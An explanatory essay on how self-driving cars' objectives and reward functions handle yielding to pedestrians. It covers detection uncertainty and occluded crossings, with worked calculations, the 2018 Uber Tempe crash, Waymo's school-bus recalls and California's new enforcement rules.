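Developers could put the duty to yield into a car's objective by making it a fixed rule, penalizing the car for not yielding, or having the car match local custom. Waymo has not published which of these, if any, its cars use.

A fixed rule for California would remove any action that fails to yield to a person in a crosswalk, as long as the car can still stop. Whether the car counts as able to stop depends on the braking rate set in the rule. At 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s, a rate of 4 m/s² exempts the car only when the person steps out less than 17.5 m ahead. At the 1.3 m/s² that passengers find comfortable, the car is exempt at anything under 43 m. The rule would then let the car in the running example, 30 m from the crosswalk, drive on, although it has plenty of room to stop.

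A fixed rule also needs a condition for when the car can set off again. The rolling starts of 2025 could come from changing that condition from "the road is clear" to "the car's path is clear", without changing the duty to stop. The shorter wait leaves less room for a pedestrian who drops a bag and turns back, so the rule also needs a minimum distance and a low starting speed.

A penalty for failing to yield lets the car weigh yielding against delay. If the penalty equals that for 60 s of delay, as in the reward by Wang and colleagues, the car stops for one person but pushes into a crowd when it expects to wait longer than a minute. Designers can also multiply the penalty by the estimated probability that the person intends to cross. The car would then stop for someone who strides out and often drive past someone who hesitates, much as Fowler described.

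Matching local custom means penalising the car for differing from the drivers around it, for example by

*k*(*y* − *h*)²,

where *y* is the share of pedestrians the car yields to, *h* is the local drivers' share and *k* is a weight. Where human drivers yield 30% of the time, a car that always yields gets a penalty of 0.49*k*, and the best score goes to a car that drives past seven people in ten. A car trained only to imitate recorded drivers would tend towards the same rate without any explicit term for it.

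| Objective | Person standing with one foot in the crosswalk | Unbroken stream of people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Stops whenever it still can | Waits for a gap |
| Penalty worth 60 s of delay | Stops if the expected delay is under 60 s | Pushes in if it expects to wait longer than 60 s |
| Match to a custom of 30% | Stops about three times in ten | Does what local drivers do |

### Legality, predictability and flow

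The simplest argument for a fixed rule is that the law requires cars to yield to people in a crosswalk, and a company has no obvious authority to exempt its cars. Ludwick's point about conflicting rules is fair for the delivery truck, where the driver must break one rule or the other. At a crosswalk there is usually no such conflict, because the law allows a car to hold up traffic when it stops for a pedestrian.

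Apart from speed, Waymo's main argument for assertiveness is predictability. David Margines, its director of product management, told the Chronicle that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other road users. He also said the company's data showed the change had made the cars safer, though SFist noted that it had not seen the data.

A car that yields can surprise the driver behind it. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. Caution doesn't appear to cause more of these crashes in general, since Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven ones. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*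 (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts 82 crashes with a stopped Waymo among 186 in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, but some of those cars may have stopped at a red light or to pick up a passenger rather than to yield.

Assertive driving is often less predictable for pedestrians. A car that always stops for a person in the crosswalk is easy to understand, but Fowler could not tell what made the cars stop even after more than 20 attempts. A car that responds mainly to forward motion also rewards the wrong behaviour by pedestrians. It stops for people who dart out, which California law forbids them to do when the car is close, and drives past those who wait politely with one foot on the road. Pedestrians learn from this to step out boldly, the same effect Millard-Ball worried cautious cars would have.

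Waymo has a better case for considering the cars in the next lane. If a Waymo car stops and they don't, a pedestrian may take the stopped car as an invitation to cross and walk in front of a moving one. Koopman suggests instead that Waymo's cars stop conspicuously for people standing in a marked crosswalk, which might encourage other drivers to stop too. Even if other drivers don't change, a fleet that always yields shortens the wait for pedestrians. If a tenth of the cars on a street always yield and the rest yield 30% of the time, the overall rate rises from 30% to 37%. With a car every 6 s, the average wait falls from 14 s to about 10 s. A fleet that matches the local rate of 30% leaves the wait at 14 s, whatever its size.

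The argument from traffic flow is strongest when a stopped car blocks many other road users, including buses and ambulances. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at or in intersections because the traffic lights had gone out, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company had to suspend service. This outage doesn't show that yielding to pedestrians would stall a fleet. When heavy foot traffic delays cars, the delay has to be weighed against the number of people crossing, since 50 pedestrians shouldn't necessarily wait for a car with one passenger. Cities can also install a signal that lets pedestrians and cars take turns.

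Pedestrians' fear is harder to measure than delay, but complaints offer some evidence of it. NBC News' *Crossing guards say driverless cars nearly hit them in crosswalks* describes 62 complaints about driverless cars, nearly all from people who said a car had almost struck them in a crosswalk. One person wrote that they had to hit a Cruise car with their hand before it stopped. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that school districts have raised concerns about crosswalks and about cars passing stopped school buses. Complaints don't show how often this happens, and a frightened person may misjudge how close a car came. Fowler wrote that no Waymo had hit him or anyone else walking in a San Francisco crosswalk, but he still concluded that the safest place around such a car is inside it.

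These arguments favour a fixed rule that the car must yield once someone is in the crosswalk. The car may set off when its path is clear by a safe margin, which keeps most of the gain in traffic flow without leaving the pedestrian to guess whether the car will stop. Local custom is a poor guide to when the car itself should yield, but the car needs a model of it to predict what other drivers will do.

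### What regulators can do

Until July 2026, police in California could not cite a driverless car for failing to yield to a pedestrian. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), state law attached moving violations to a human driver's licence. Police could still issue parking tickets, which go to a vehicle's registered owner. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totalling $65,065, or about $110 each.

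Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who sees an alleged traffic violation by a self-driving car can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. According to *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the officer leaves the notice in the car, hands it to a manufacturer's representative or sends it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as a danger to others. If the manufacturer misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit.

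The notices carry no fines or licence points. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that repeated or severe violations may lead to "incremental enforcement actions", up to the loss of a company's permit. State senator Dave Cortese, who has proposed stricter oversight, told CBS News in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that the rules may not change much in the short term. The notices could still cost companies money indirectly. In *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*, Garcia (2026) expects them to affect the evidence that companies must disclose in lawsuits.

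Fines would not necessarily make yielding worthwhile either. At $20 an hour, the 8 s that a car loses by stopping are worth about 4 cents. A hypothetical $250 fine would outweigh that loss, on average, only if police caught more than about one in 5,600 failures to yield. The threat of losing a permit gives the company a reason to treat yielding as a rule, though it doesn't give designers a dollar figure to put into a weighted sum.

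The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather in which it operates (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It has already banned Waymo from motorways. The ban took effect on 11 November 2026, after three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone and another reportedly failed to comply with a police traffic break (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Its cars can still operate on ordinary streets, and the ban lasts until the company shows that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The DMV can therefore act on dangerous conduct before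 anyone is hurt, and could in principle do the same for a pattern of failures to yield.

The new data rules may instead encourage companies to make their cars yield less. They require reports on hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and a car can reduce both by yielding less. A car that drives smoothly past someone waiting in a crosswalk adds nothing to either count, and the DMV may learn of the failure to yield only if a police officer sees it or the pedestrian complains.

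## How sure the car must be before it brakes

Even a fixed rule to yield to anyone in a crosswalk doesn't specify what the car should do when its software is only 60% confident that somebody is there. Most of the reward functions described so far don't either. They use quantities such as the distance to the pedestrian or the speed of an impact, which a simulator can supply exactly but a car on a street has to estimate.

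### Estimates instead of facts

Perception software gives each detection a confidence score, and engineers choose the cutoff above which a detection counts. A lower cutoff finds more of the people present, but also produces more false detections, in which bins, posters or reflections are taken for people. Each detection also gets a class, such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. A wrong class can make the predicted path wrong, because the software predicts different movement for a cyclist than for someone on foot.

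A car can allow for these errors without a new reward function. If *b*(*s*) is the probability the car assigns to a possible situation *s*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in that situation, the car should choose the action with the highest average,

Σ *b*(*s*) × *r*(*s*, *a*).

Engineers call this kind of model a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) because the true state is hidden and the car has to infer it from observations.

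Some planners act on the most likely outcome instead of averaging over all the possible ones. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 1,000 and the person at the kerb has a 5% chance of stepping into the car's path. The average penalty for driving on is 50. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome assumes that the person will stay put, so it calculates a penalty of zero, however large the collision penalty is.

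### What an alarm is worth

Steps into the road are rare, so even a good predictor gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people at the roadside steps out, and the predictor catches 95% of them but also gives a false alarm for 2% of the people who stay put. For 100,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Steps out | Stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are correct, so after an alarm there is about a 4.5% chance that the person will step out. A car that brakes at every alarm makes about 21 needless stops for every useful one. If the car would hit everyone who steps out unless it brakes at the alarm, braking gives a higher expected reward only when the penalty for a collision is more than about 21 times the penalty for a needless stop.

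In general, the chance that an alarm is correct is

*rh*/(*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*),

where *r* is the share of people who step out, *h* the share of those whom the predictor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate. The table shows how the result changes with each of them.

| Share who step out | Caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct | Break-even weight of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
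| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 4.8% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.2% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 2% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 2% | 0.5% | 210 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes an alarm about seven times as likely to be correct, while detecting every pedestrian barely changes that likelihood. The car should also give the same alarm more weight outside a school when children are going home than on an empty road at noon.

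A weight of 21 is low compared with the earlier calculation in money, which made a collision as bad as 13 million stops of 8 s each. Of the 97,907 people who set off no alarm, five step out anyway, or about 1 in 20,000, so a car that weighted a collision more than about 20,000 times as heavily as a stop would stop for everyone at the roadside. At a weight of 13 million, driving past without an alarm would be justified only if the predictor missed at most about one in 13,000 of the people who step out.

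In practice the car has better options than stopping fully for everyone. It can often wait until the person moves and then avoid a collision by braking hard. If late braking would prevent nine collisions in ten, braking at the alarm prevents only the remaining tenth, so the break-even weights rise tenfold. The car can also ease off the accelerator, which delays it by a second or two instead of eight.

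The car can instead wait for a second reading. A second alarm would raise the chance that the person steps out from 4.5% to 69% if the errors in the two readings were independent, but they rarely are, since a poster of a person looks like a person in every frame. At 10 m/s, the car also travels 5 m for every half-second it waits.

### How comfort raises the bar

False alarms are unpleasant for passengers, so designers have a reason to penalize braking. Suppose the penalty is 200 units for a collision and 8 units for the delay of a stop. If an alarm has a 4.5% chance of being correct, driving on has an expected penalty of about 9 units, so the car brakes. If the designers add a comfort penalty of 4 units, the penalty for stopping rises to 12 and the car drives on, even towards all 95 of the people the predictor correctly picked out. The collision penalty would have to rise above 264 before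 the car braked for the alarm again.

A comfort term matters this much only when the collision penalty is small. If the penalty were 20,000, the car would brake with or without the comfort term. But many published rewards have collision penalties of 100 or less, so their comfort terms are worth checking.

If the comfort penalty grows with braking strength, a car that waits for certainty to avoid the penalty can also end up with a larger one, because it must brake harder to stop later.

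Some designs set the required certainty directly. In the emergency-braking reward by Asodia and colleagues, the safety term turns on only when a risk score passes 0.75. If that score were the true probability of a collision, a pedestrian with a 4.5% chance of stepping out would score far below the threshold.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

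The car's radar first picked up Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact. The table shows how the software classified her from then on and where it expected her to go. The last column, calculated from the recorded speeds, gives the steady braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
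| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and the next lane | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |

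For the first three seconds, the car could have stopped with braking of 4 m/s² or less. But the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and every time it changed her class, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept a class long enough to build a new record, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

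At 1.5 s, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 s this was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² or with jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software was designed to hold off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

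Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about sudden braking, because other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of their 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

If a collision was still avoidable after the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The collision with Herzberg was no longer avoidable by then, so the software sounded the alert and began a plan for a gentle slowdown 0.2 s before impact. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

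At that stage, the jerk limit did more harm than the delay. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 s remained. Even if the car had started braking at once, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. Without the jerk limit, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, with about a fifth of the energy.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system started braking 1.4 s before the original moment of impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time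 to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

### Perception and specification in Tempe

The changing classifications were a fault of perception. The other faults came from what Uber's engineers had specified:

| Fault | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Her class kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | Perception | The software expected her to move like a vehicle or a bicycle |
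| Each change of class erased her earlier positions | Specification of the prediction | Someone walking steadily across the road seemed to be standing still |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no assigned goal | Specification of the prediction | The software did not start from the assumption that such a person might be crossing |
| Braking waited for one second | Specification of the response | The car covered another 19 m |
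| No hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Specification of the objective | The software had no reason to soften the impact |

The software had no provision for people crossing outside crosswalks, but that probably mattered less than its erasing the woman's earlier positions. According to the NTSB, it could still use someone's speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have calculated that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, however it classified her.

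The last fault is in the reward function, or whatever the car uses instead. Uber's rules treated all unavoidable crashes the same, as a fixed collision penalty does.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking drugs. The software's delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road, but she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber's engineers had in effect assumed that a human would step in when the software held back, and the company did too little to check this assumption.

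Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a crash less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started controlled braking more than 4 s before the impact. By the figures in the table, stopping from there would have needed a deceleration of only about 2.6 m/s². This is Uber's own claim, but it is plausible because the sensors had detected the pedestrian by then.

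### School buses

A rule that makes the car stop at a clear signal seems to avoid most of this uncertainty. As Blad explains, every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off. A car that obeys doesn't need to predict what any child will do, but it must recognise the signal and stay stopped until the bus switches the signal off.

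The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 after one of the company's cars drove around a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been similar incidents before.

Waymo's December 2025 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why its cars stopped or slowed to stop for school buses and then set off again too early. Waymo had programmed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

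This prediction error did harm only because the software ranked keeping out of the bus's way above stopping for it. With the opposite ranking, the car would have stayed still however wrong the prediction was. Waymo's update essentially reversed the ranking. The company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, and said the fault had led to 12 citations but no collisions.

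An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

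A single wrong answer should not necessarily have been enough to set the car moving. Suppose the car's own estimate was a 90% chance that the signals were active, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.01)/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3%.

When children are boarding, an 8% chance is far too high for the car to keep driving, and another look takes only a few seconds. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published how confident its car was or how it combines that confidence with a worker's answer. But a car that treats the answer as certain discards the evidence from its own sensors.

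The four passing cars were also poor evidence that the bus was not loading, though a planner that learns from other drivers might treat them as such. Blad cites an estimate that American drivers break school-bus laws 42 million times a year. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that, according to Austin officials, human drivers commit the vast majority of the thousands of violations recorded there. Nobody has published how many buses Waymo's cars met in Austin, so it isn't possible to say whether they do better or worse than human drivers.

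The incidents continued after the recall. Blad reports that by late January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 23 and Atlanta's schools had counted nine. On 19 December, a month after the update, a Waymo in Austin drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* to examine whether Waymo's earlier recall, a software update, had fixed its vehicles' school bus safety violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had completed the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software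 Fix* (2026), NHTSA closed its 2025 investigation in favour of the query and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. The query was still open on 20 November 2026, and NHTSA has not found that the update failed. If the update did fall short, NHTSA could demand another recall.

The Austin incident suggests that the update may have worked but not been enough. Ranking the duty to stop above everything else doesn't help if the car or a person advising it decides that the duty doesn't apply.

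A signal can also disappear from view while it still matters. Waymo issued a separate recall in November 2026 over officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo hasn't publicly explained what the software did between losing sight of the officer and the collision. A rule that depends on a visible signal has to specify how long the car should retain it after the signal is hidden. Uber's engineers got this wrong by having their software erase Herzberg's earlier positions.

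### When detectors miss some people more often

So far this section has assumed the same error rates for everyone, but detectors find some groups of people less reliably than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight research pedestrian detectors on labelled street images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Differences by gender and skin tone were smaller overall. The detectors used only camera images, so the figures can't be applied to cars now on the road. Waymo's cars, for example, also carry lidar and radar, although children are smaller targets for those sensors too.

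Herzberg's death suggests that people whose outline doesn't match one of the car's object classes are also at risk. Someone pushing a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist, and people in wheelchairs or carrying large loads could be similarly hard to classify.

A reward function based on the assumption that the car detects all pedestrians equally well can hide differences between adults and children. Suppose a detector misses 5% of adults and 20% of children, and one pedestrian in 20 is a child. It then misses 5.75% of people overall. Reducing the children's rate to 5% would lower the total to 5%, but so would reducing the adults' rate from 5% to 4.2%. An objective that counts only total collisions would reward both improvements equally. Engineers would probably choose the second, because recordings contain far more adults to train on. Each child would then be almost five times as likely as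 an adult to go undetected.

A larger penalty for hitting a child has little effect when the detector misses the child, because the planner multiplies the penalty by the probability that a child is there, and that probability is then close to zero. The error can also get into the training signal. If a company uses the same detector to score recorded drives, the missed child isn't in the record, so driving past at full speed gets a full score.

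Designers can instead set a separate limit on missed detections for each group and use hand-labelled images to check that the system meets it. They can also lower the detection cutoff near schools when children are about. The car would brake needlessly more often there, but more people step out on those streets, so a larger share of alarms would be correct at any given false-alarm rate.

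## How fast to drive past places the car cannot see

Lowering a detector's cutoff doesn't help with a child behind a parked van, because the van blocks the car's sensors, which is called *occlusion*. Many of the rewards described so far use distance or time to collision, neither of which can be calculated for someone the car hasn't detected. A collision penalty can still teach a car to slow down near parked vans, but only if people step out from behind them during training. The car also has to slow down before it has any sign that a particular van is hiding someone.

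### The speed that sight distance allows

Let *s* be the sight distance, meaning how far ahead a hidden person would be when they first come into view. Setting the car's stopping distance equal to *s* gives

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *s*,

with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a* as before. Multiplying by 2*a* gives the quadratic *v*² + 2*atv* − 2*as* = 0, and its positive solution is the highest speed at which the car can still stop:

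*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*as*).

With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the limits are:

| Sight distance | Hard braking (7 m/s²) | Gentler braking (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) | 4.2 m/s (15 km/h) |
| 10 m | 8.8 m/s (32 km/h) | 6.4 m/s (23 km/h) |
| 20 m | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) | 9.6 m/s (34 km/h) |

Designers have to decide which column to use. If a car brakes at the 1.3 m/s² that passengers find comfortable, it can drive at only 4.5 m/s with 10 m of sight distance. It seems reasonable to plan on hard braking instead, provided that the road is dry and nobody is following closely. People rarely step out from behind any given van, so passengers would seldom feel a hard stop.

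The car can also improve its view by moving away from the van. Suppose its sensor passes 1.5 m to the side of the van, and a person is about to step out 1 m beyond the van's front end, half a metre back from its outer edge. By similar triangles, the car sees the person once the sensor is 1.5 × 1/0.5 = 3 m short of the van's front end, or 4 m from the person's line. If the car moves a metre further from the van, that distance grows to 6 m. Ignoring the bonnet in front of the sensor, the speed limit under hard braking rises from 4.8 to 6.3 m/s.

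The formula is cautious in that it ignores the time a person who has just come into view needs to reach the car's path. If the car is 10 m away and travelling at 10 m/s, it arrives in one second. An adult walks 1.4 m in that time, while a running child might cover 3 m. If the gap between the van and the car's path is 1.5 m, the front of the car arrives just before the adult but after the child. A designer who relies on this extra time has to assume a top speed for hidden people.

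### What a few metres per second do to a pedestrian

*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality during a vehicle-pedestrian crash* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pools earlier studies. It estimates that a pedestrian's risk of death is about 5% at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h, and that the odds of death rise by about 11% for each extra km/h.

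Severe injuries become common at lower speeds than deaths do. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Tefft, 2013) used American crashes from the 1990s to estimate a 10% risk of severe injury at 17 mph (28 km/h) and 50% at 33 mph (53 km/h). A 70-year-old had about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit almost 12 mph faster.

Impact speed rises much faster than approach speed. If a person appears 10 m ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second, the impact speed is √(*v*² − 2*a*(*s* − *vt*)). The last column applies the pooled estimate of Hussain and colleagues, which is less reliable at the lowest speeds:

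| Approach speed | Impact speed | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 m/s | Stops in time | None |
| 10 m/s | 5.5 m/s (20 km/h) | About 2% |
| 12 m/s | 9.4 m/s (34 km/h) | About 7% |
| 14 m/s | 12.4 m/s (45 km/h) | About 20% |

Raising the approach speed from 10 to 12 m/s saves half a second over 30 m and more than triples the risk of death. A fixed collision penalty would be the same for each of the last three rows.

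### Thornton's occluded crossing

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) gives an early specification of this problem, small enough to examine in full. A large vehicle stopped beside a crosswalk on a two-lane road at Stanford University hides part of the crosswalk. The self-driving car follows a fixed path around the vehicle, and a POMDP controls only the car's speed.

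| Part of the model | Specification |
|---|---|
| Hidden and known state | Speed up to 10 m/s in steps of 1 m/s; position on a 60 m path in steps of 0.5 m; whether a pedestrian is crossing |
| Actions | Multiply the desired speed by 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% |
| Observations | How much of the road ahead is hidden, in 10 levels; whether a detector reports a crossing pedestrian |
| Reward for reaching the end of the path | +100 |
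| Penalty for not yielding to a crossing pedestrian | −50 |
| Penalty for exceeding 6 m/s when no crossing pedestrian is visible | −5 |

To measure how much is hidden, the program divides the road into a grid of tiles, three per metre, reaching 70 m ahead and 8 m to each side. That range imitates the lidar on Stanford's test car. The program marks each tile as free, occupied or hidden, and counts the hidden ones. Before its first observation, the car puts the chance that someone is crossing at 50%, and it updates that figure after every observation. The model assumes that a pedestrian in the crosswalk stands still.

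Thornton describes the −5 as orders of magnitude smaller than "the collision cost", but her list of rewards contains no separate collision term. The car loses 50 for failing to yield whether it misses the person by a metre or hits them at full speed. This omission matters more at an occluded crossing than elsewhere, because the car may detect the person too late to avoid an impact, and the reward should then favour a slower one. In *PORCA*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2018) gave a planner for driving through crowds a collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed, by the same formula as in the strictest reward that Knox and colleagues examined. But they assumed that the car knows where every pedestrian is and has to infer only where each one is going, so their planner does not account for hidden pedestrians.

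Thornton compared the POMDP with an "oracle" controller, which had information about the pedestrian from the start, and a simple baseline, which reduced the car's speed in proportion to the number of hidden tiles.

When the pedestrian was hidden, the oracle yielded as intended. The baseline slowed while the parked vehicle blocked much of its view, then sped up as the view opened and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The baseline's rule treats every hidden tile alike, so a tile behind a hedge slows the car as much as a tile on the crosswalk. The POMDP car slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck behind the parked vehicle. When the pedestrian was visible, both the baseline and the POMDP car stopped for the pedestrian, although the POMDP car barely got around the parked vehicle first.

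Thornton attributes the car getting stuck partly to its steering software, which planned over a shorter distance as the car slowed. At 2 m/s, the software could no longer find a way around the vehicle. She adds that uncertainty about the pedestrian made the car too conservative.

The reward numbers also favour very low speeds. There is no penalty for time, so waiting only reduces the car's reward by discounting the +100. Thornton doesn't give the discount factor, but if it were 0.95 per decision, waiting for one decision would lose at most 5 points, while moving with someone in the crosswalk loses 50. Stopping would then be better whenever the chance of a crossing pedestrian was above about 10%. Slowing from full speed to a tenth of the desired speed doesn't reduce the penalty for not yielding either.

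Thornton's solution method, QMDP, made the problem worse. It simplifies the calculation by assuming that the car will know the true situation after its next action, so it assigns no value to edging forward for a better view. Edging forward does gather information, since it lets a driver see round a parked vehicle, but Thornton considered the method suitable because she held that none of the car's actions did so.

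She presented the results as preliminary, and they cover only two scenes, but they show the baseline and the POMDP failing for different reasons. The baseline had no estimate of whether anyone was there. The POMDP had one, but its reward favored stopping at almost any doubt.

### Separating the values in the reward

Thornton later used *value-sensitive design*, a method that starts from the interests of everyone affected and turns them into engineering requirements. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, summarise the resulting reward as

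*r* = legality + safety + efficiency + smoothness.

The legality and safety terms encourage the car to stop when someone is in the crosswalk. The efficiency term rewards speed when the crosswalk is empty, and the smoothness term penalises abrupt changes in acceleration. The car also accounts for whether a pedestrian is distracted, walking or stopped. Unlike the 2018 version, this reward directly discourages the car from waiting for ever.

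Kapania and colleagues compared it with a controller that follows written rules and has four modes: drive, yield, brake hard and speed up. They ran each controller through 750 simulated crossings with a speed limit of 4.5 m/s, and both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian every time. The rule-based controller did so because it had an explicit stopping point, and the other did so because of the legality and safety terms.

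Both controllers had the pedestrian's position, so the comparison doesn't show how either would handle a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. For efficiency, Kapania and colleagues required the car to yield only once a pedestrian starts to cross. At a hidden kerb, the car can't observe the start of the crossing and may not detect the person until it is too close to stop. In the simulations, the mode for speeding up let a car that was too close to stop clear the crosswalk while staying at least 2 m from the pedestrian, but this was safe only because the car had the pedestrian's exact position.

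### How likely someone is to be there

*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) backs up a POMDP planner with a separate emergency braking system. The planner chooses the approach speed, can brake at up to 4 m/s², and can move the car sideways within its lane. The emergency system monitors for imminent collisions and can brake at 10 m/s².

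The emergency system lets the car approach faster. With the 0.4 s sensing and braking delay from Schratter and colleagues' simulations, the sight-distance formula gives a speed limit of 7.5 m/s for a sight distance of 10 m if the car can brake at only 4 m/s², and 10.7 m/s if it can brake at 10 m/s². They likewise found that the combined system could avoid every collision at a higher average speed than the planner alone. A wet road would remove much of this advantage, because tyres can't deliver 10 m/s² on it.

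Schratter and colleagues' planner assigns equal probability to every place where someone could be hidden, and it also needs an assumed probability that a person will appear. They tried a range of values for the second probability. As it went up, the car passed the hidden area more slowly, hit fewer people and needed fewer emergency stops. They then chose the settings that gave no collisions and the highest average speed.

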